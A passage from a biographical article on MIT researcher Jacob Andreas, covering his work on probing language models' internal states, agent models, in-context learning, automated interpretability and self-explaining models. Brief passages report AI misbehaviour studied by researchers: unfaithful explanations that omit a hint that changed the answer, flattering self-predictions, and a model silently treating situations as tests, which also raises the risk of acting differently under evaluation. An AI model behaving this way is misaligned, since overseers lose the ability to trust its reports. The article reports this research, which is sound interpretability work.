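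| Method | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, all beakers | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

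The figures for whole situations are the most informative, because always guessing the most common state for individual items in TextWorld already scores 81.8%, compared with T5's 96.9%. For whole situations, the best guess scores less than 10% and T5 scores 53.8%. Most of this ability came from the ordinary text. Without the extra training on TextWorld, T5 still scored 38.9%, whereas a network trained only on TextWorld scored 14.4%. Even so, the probe failed on nearly half of the situations in a game that most people would find very simple.

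*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) raised the objection that the probe in this study could also find information that the model doesn't use. A powerful probe might also work out the answer itself from traces of the words, so Li and colleagues used a simple one and compared its results with those from an untrained network. To find out whether the language model used the information, they edited its internal representations in Alchemy and checked what it wrote next.

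1. They wrote two texts with the same starting beakers. One ended with an instruction that emptied the first beaker, and the other with an instruction that emptied the second.
2. They ran both through the model and saved the numbers for the words that introduced the beakers.
3. They took the numbers from the first text and replaced the part for the second beaker with the corresponding part from the second text. The model had never read a text in which both were empty.
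4. The model wrote the next instruction from this mixture. If it used the stored contents, it should stop trying to pour from, drain or mix either beaker.

With the mixture, 75.4% of T5's instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% from the two unedited versions. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. The edited numbers therefore affect what the models write, which the probe alone couldn't show. But the researchers replaced all the numbers for the beaker's description, not only the information the probe detects, so the models could be using information about the beaker's contents in a different form. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model's mistakes come from a wrong representation or from failing to use a correct one.

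*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* proposes adding written descriptions of the beakers' true contents to the training text as an alternative to probes. A user can then prompt the model for the contents. On Alchemy, this improved both the model's descriptions of the contents and its prediction of the text.

### Language models as agent models

In December 2022, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) considered what a language model can learn from text written by people who disagree about the world. A model trained on many people's writing has no reason to acquire a single set of beliefs or goals. But each document usually comes from someone with their own beliefs and goals, and knowing something about that person helps predict the next word. For example, a plausible ending for "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that..." has to fit the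 other beliefs of someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient, even if almost nobody does.

Andreas claimed that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, or of people in the text. He also claimed that these representations influence what the models write next, much as a person's state of mind influences what they write. He limited both claims to some contexts and didn't argue that the models were like humans in general.

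Andreas illustrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has one author. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. He trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles without labels showing who wrote them.

About a third of the articles the model generated fitted each type of author, so the model could write consistently from one viewpoint at a time even though its training data as a whole were contradictory. A probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal representation partway through an article. When Andreas started the model from the average representation for the first type, 89% of the statements it generated matched that type's beliefs.

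For real language models, Andreas relied on three earlier studies:

- **Intentions.** Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews in 2017. The activity of one neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting it by hand changed the tone of the reviews the model wrote.
- **Beliefs.** The probing and editing experiments by Li and colleagues suggested that a model can represent the state of the world as a text's author understands it.
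- **Desires.** Stephanie Lin and colleagues tested models on questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories.

The evidence for desires is the weakest. The question-answering study changed the prompt and measured the answers, but didn't look for a representation of the author's goal inside the model.

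Andreas also acknowledged many failures by language models. He opened with a passage in which GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always made it for them in childhood. Even with Professor Smith in the prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong. Other researchers had found that models struggled with negation and with keeping track of who or what a text refers to. He suggested several causes. Training texts rarely come with information about the author's beliefs and goals, the models of the time could take in only a few thousand word fragments at once, and they did a fixed amount of computation for each one, whereas planning can take much longer. He expected robust agents to need new kinds of model, with text-only training as a starting point.

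His account of the beaker experiment overstates the 2021 results. He wrote that the edited models never tried to pour from a beaker edited to be empty, but only 84.5% of T5's instructions and 64.8% of BART's made sense with that beaker empty.

A 2023 paper complicates the second claim. In it, Kevin Liu, Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Andreas studied why language models' predictions disagree with their internal representations of truthfulness. If the two disagree, finding a belief inside a model isn't enough to predict what it will write.

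### Honors

Andreas received MIT's Kolokotrones Education Award in 2021 for his teaching. He had taught introductory machine learning in his first year and natural language processing from 2020. According to MIT EECS, he developed advanced courses on the subject and exercises on the social and ethical issues that machine learning raises.

Samsung (2021) also named him one of its five AI Researchers of the Year. The award came with $30,000 and was open to researchers aged 35 or under, according to the University of Illinois' *Samsung AI Researcher of the Year Award* (2021) notice. A Sony Faculty Innovation Award the same year helped fund MILAN and *Language Models as Agent Models*. He also won an Amazon Research Award for a project on summarizing deep networks and their decisions in natural language. His curriculum vitae lists the award under 2022, but Amazon Science's *Natural Language Summaries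 of Deep Networks and Decisions* page lists it in the fall 2021 round. The National Academy of Sciences named him a Kavli Fellow in 2022.

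## Wider attention, new work on self-explaining models and tenure, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, shortly before Andreas published "Language Models as Agent Models". The public began asking questions that had mostly interested specialists, such as whether a language model believes anything. Over the next four years Andreas went from assistant professor to tenured professor, and his research moved toward training language models to describe themselves accurately.

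### Promotions, honors and teaching

In 2023 Andreas received a CAREER award, a National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty who combine research with teaching. That February he also won the Junior Bose Award, the MIT School of Engineering's teaching prize for junior faculty, and on July 1 he became an associate professor without tenure.

In his second semester, Andreas took over his main course, Natural Language Processing, which had last run in 2017, according to MIT CSAIL's *Jacob Andreas honored with Junior Bose Award for Excellence in Teaching*. By the time he took over, a standard set of neural network components could handle problems that had once needed specialized models, so he and his co-instructor Jim Glass had to decide which older methods still mattered. Andreas prefers to start with particular programs or sentences and let students find the general idea themselves,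 an approach he partly credits to Klein.

According to the MIT computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling, the course has since grown into a two-course sequence that enrolls several hundred students each semester and anchors MIT's major in artificial intelligence and decision-making (MIT Department of Chemistry, *Jacob Andreas and Brett McGuire named Edgerton Award winners*). In 2020 Andreas served on an MIT dean's group on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing, the subject of some of his class exercises.

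Andreas received a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2024, worth $75,000 according to the Sloan Foundation's *Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowship for Jacob Andreas in Computer Science* (2024). That year he also shared a best paper award at NAACL with Zhuang and Fedorenko for their study of images and word learning.

In April 2026, MIT gave Andreas and the chemist Brett McGuire the Harold E. Edgerton Faculty Achievement Award, which honors younger faculty for teaching, research and service. In its notice, the chemistry department credits Andreas with a paper award from the National Accrediting Agency for Clinical Laboratory Sciences. This is a mistaken expansion of NAACL, which stands for the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

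On April 29, MIT and IBM launched their joint Computing Research Lab, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026). They named Andreas and Kenney Ng of IBM Research co-leads for AI, MIT Physics reported. The lab replaced the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, founded in 2017, and added quantum computing to the research program.

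The earlier lab funded Andreas's first major MIT project, on languages with little training data. In MIT AeroAstro's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab seed to signal*, he says this support let him start his group and recruit students. The lab also supplied computing power just as the field was turning to large language models. His tenure took effect two months after the new lab opened.

### Learning from a few examples, and whale calls

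Some of the group's most widely noticed papers from this period continued the doctoral work on learning from a few examples. Language models can learn this way without any change to their weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt contains a few film reviews with star ratings and then a new review, the model can often predict the missing rating.

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, presented at ICLR in 2023, Ekin Akyürek, Andreas and colleagues at Google and Stanford studied a case simple enough to analyze. They trained small networks on sequences of inputs and outputs, with a different linear rule for each sequence, and compared the networks' predictions with those of textbook methods for fitting a line. They proved that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can carry out one step of such a method in a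 fixed number of layers, however many numbers each input contains. The trained networks' predictions closely matched those of the textbook methods, and which method fit best depended on the network's depth and the noise in the data. This makes it plausible that in-context learning is ordinary statistical learning carried out inside the network, though fitting lines is much simpler than tasks such as rating films.

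Akyürek, Andreas and colleagues updated a model's weights at test time in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (ICML 2025). They used ARC, a benchmark of colored-grid puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few before-and-after examples and apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, their system made practice puzzles by holding out one of the examples and by rotating or flipping the grids, then trained briefly on them before attempting the original. This extra training raised accuracy as much as sixfold, and a model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the public validation puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored more than 75% on a separate test set in December 2024, later general-purpose models passed 90%, and ARC's creators have released harder versions.

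Andreas also looked for reusable parts in animal communication. Sperm whales communicate in short bursts of clicks called codas, which biologists had sorted into types by the number and timing of the clicks. Pratyusha Sharma, Andreas and colleagues analyzed 8,719 codas recorded in the Caribbean and published the results in *Nature Communications* in 2024. They found that each coda combines one of 18 rhythms with one of five tempos. Whales also stretch or compress a coda slightly, often matching the whale they are exchanging calls with, and sometimes add an extra click. The system can therefore produce many more distinct calls than the earlier list of types suggested. *The New York Times* called the system an "alphabet", but the study didn't show that any of the combinations have meaning for whales.

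### Automated interpretability

In automated interpretability, researchers use one model to describe or test how another works, instead of inspecting it by hand. MILAN, the group's earlier system, worked from a fixed set of images, so it could not check whether a neuron was responding to what those images had in common or to something else in them.

At ICML in 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann, Andreas, Torralba and colleagues presented MAIA, a system that could run its own experiments. It combined a language model that also processes images with software tools for finding the pictures that activate a neuron most, generating new pictures and editing existing ones. In one case, the top pictures for a neuron showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA listed several possible explanations and generated images to distinguish between them. Adding a bow tie to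 a picture of a face raised the neuron's activity, which suggested that the neuron responded to neckwear.

MAIA's descriptions predicted neurons' responses to new images better than the earlier system's did, and often about as well as descriptions by human experts. But MAIA could settle on an early guess and run experiments mainly to confirm it. Each explanation also required an outside model to run a series of experiments, which becomes expensive for a network with millions of parts to explain.

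### Training models to explain themselves

A language model's explanation of its answer may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: B" and the model switches its answer to B. Earlier studies had found that models often don't mention the hint when they explain themselves.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues tried to make models' explanations of themselves accurate through training. Andreas is the senior author of the paper, which first appeared in November 2025. It lists both him and Belinda Li as affiliated with MIT and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

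The researchers call the model under study the target. They train a second model, the explainer, to answer questions about it. The explainer may start as a copy of the target or as a different model altogether. For each question q about a target M, an existing interpretability method T supplies the correct answer, and training minimizes the average of

−log p(T(M, q) | q)

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer. The experiments used three kinds of question.

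- **What does this feature respond to?** A feature is a direction in the target's internal representations, found by a separate program, that tends to become active on related inputs. One that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" should get the description "city names". The correct answers come from Neuronpedia, a public database of feature descriptions. The explainer receives the feature's numbers in the place where its input would normally have a word.
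- **What would happen if part of the computation changed?** The target completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace some of its internal numbers with the corresponding ones from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer becomes "Italy". The explainer has to predict the result.
- **Did the hint matter?** The researchers run the target on a multiple-choice question with a hint and again without it. The explainer has to predict whether removing the hint changes the answer, and to what.

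On the last two, the main target was Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After training, a copy of Qwen got the hint questions exactly right 83.4% of the time, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way to explain Qwen, got 58.1%. On changes to the internal computation, Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. Without training, Qwen scored only 8.9% on the hint questions and 5.0% on the internal changes. It predicted that removing the hint would matter in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it did in about half.

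The target model for features was Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column of the table gives a language model's rating of how well each description matched the reference on features left out of training. The last column covers complete internal representations, which the explainers had not trained on. It shows how well the description predicts where in a text the representation's pattern is active, and 100 is a perfect correlation.

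| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Left-out features | Complete representations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. But the previous version of Llama, in the second row, explained the target as well as the target's own copy did, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations. The larger Llama's results fit this account too. It scored 33.8 after first learning to convert the target's numbers into its own format, and 12.6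 without that step.

The hint results have another possible explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out the question again, which requires Qwen's knowledge but no insight into what happened the first time. Llama would be at a disadvantage on that task no matter how the explanations worked.

A clearer practical gain is the small amount of labeled data needed. With 0.8% of the labeled features, Llama reached 71% of its final score for matching the reference descriptions, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. Someone who has labeled a small share of a model's features could therefore get usable descriptions of many more.

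The explainer also changes during training while the target stays fixed, so strictly speaking it learns to describe the model as it was before training. The labels it learns from are imperfect too. Its descriptions predicted the activity of held-out features slightly better than the reference labels did (45.1 against 43.3).

### The case for self-explanation, and the evidence in 2026

Andreas made a public case for this approach in *Learning the language of machine learning* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT profile from November. He suggested that instead of relying on external tools, researchers might "train models to talk about themselves in a way that is accurate". He is more cautious in his paper with Li and Guo. They recommend checking self-explanations against other methods whenever the stakes are high, and warn that users may trust the explanations too much. They also say that a model that understands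 itself better could be better at deception, for example by behaving differently during a test. External tools are still necessary because they supply the answers that the explainer learns from.

The strongest evidence against trusting models' self-reports came in September 2026. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, behaved in situations such as being pressed to abandon a correct answer, then asked each model to predict its own behavior. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to what they did (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is perfect). The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

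But it was 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when the researchers used the other models' predictions about themselves. The answers seemed to draw on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. They were also flattering, since the models predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Most of these tests used models that had not been specially trained to explain themselves, so they don't contradict the results from Andreas's group, which also found untrained models unreliable. Blandfort and Pawar's experiment is more relevant because they trained models on records of the models' own behavior. The models became better at predicting the behavior covered in training, but the training also changed that behavior. The improvement did not transfer broadly, as it would have to for a model to explain itself in unfamiliar situations.

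*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers trained a model to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character's preferences about things like noise and price were randomly generated, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense, and it never saw them written out. The researchers then asked it to state them. Early in training, its choices already fit the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its statements bore little relation to its choices (0.25). After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

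They also compared which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for reporting, in 32 pairs of models that chose equally well. The overlap averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, which suggests that accurate reports came from the same internal information as the choices. A test like this could help where nobody can check a report directly. So far it covers one narrow task, and in the main series of models, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately.

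In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for labeled explanations. Working at Anthropic, they trained one copy of a model to turn an internal representation into text and another to rebuild the representation from that text alone. The rebuilding fails if the text leaves out too much. Andreas's 2017 work on translating neuralese had faced the same shortage of paired examples. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without saying so. The training does not directly reward accurate text, so the team checked its main findings by other means.

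### Public statements

Andreas made his most detailed public comments on the risks of language models in *3 Questions*, a May 2023 MIT interview (Gordon, 2023). He had asked ChatGPT to describe his group's research, and it named five papers. Four did not exist, and the fifth was by a colleague in Britain he had never written with.

He thought it unclear whether anything inside such a model corresponded to a belief about the world, partly because the architecture has no obvious place to store one. His emphasis was more skeptical than in "Language Models as Agent Models" five months earlier, but the two positions are compatible, since a model could represent many people's beliefs without having any of its own. He saw this as a limitation of the models of the time and expected it to shrink.

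His main short-term worry was errors that are hard to notice. Faulty code from a language model looks right, and in 2023 he considered it an open question whether checking such code took less work than writing it. He saw some danger that rushing to deploy the tools would lead to "a world where everything's a little bit worse". He was also optimistic that people could fix these problems and use the technology to escape a good deal of drudgery.

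By November 2026, all the students he was advising could use coding agents. He told Zewe that a deep understanding of how the technology works would set them apart.

Andreas has also given talks to government bodies. His curriculum vitae lists one to the US House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in September 2023 and one to the UK AI Safety Institute in May 2024. The entries give only the hosts and dates, so they don't show his position on policy.

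### The group and its graduates

MIT Lingo's *Advising statement* describes a group of eight doctoral students and three postdoctoral researchers, some of them shared with other advisers. Andreas wants to keep the group small enough for everyone to know what the others are doing, and expects it to settle at six to eight students and no more than two postdocs. About half of the members arrived with experience in NLP, and the rest came from machine learning, mathematics or cognitive science. Most now work on language models, studying how they work, how people can pass knowledge and goals to them, and how to train them to detect gaps in their knowledge.

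Andreas writes in the statement that papers should produce insight rather than better scores, and that the group generally avoids problems with established leaderboards. The work on ARC was an exception. He also encourages students to try different problems and collaborators, even if their research doesn't form a coherent body of work by graduation.

The November 2026 profile pictured Andreas with the graduate students Alan Sun, Linlu Qiu and Itamar Pres, none of whom is listed among the doctoral students on his March 2025 curriculum vitae. Three of his first five students had finished by then. Lio Wong went to Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher, Athul Paul Jacob to the investment firm General Catalyst, and Evan Hernandez to OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors. Of the postdocs he shared with Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova joined the psychology faculty at Georgia Tech and Chengxu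 Zhuang went to OpenAI. Several undergraduates who worked with the group began doctorates at Berkeley or Carnegie Mellon.
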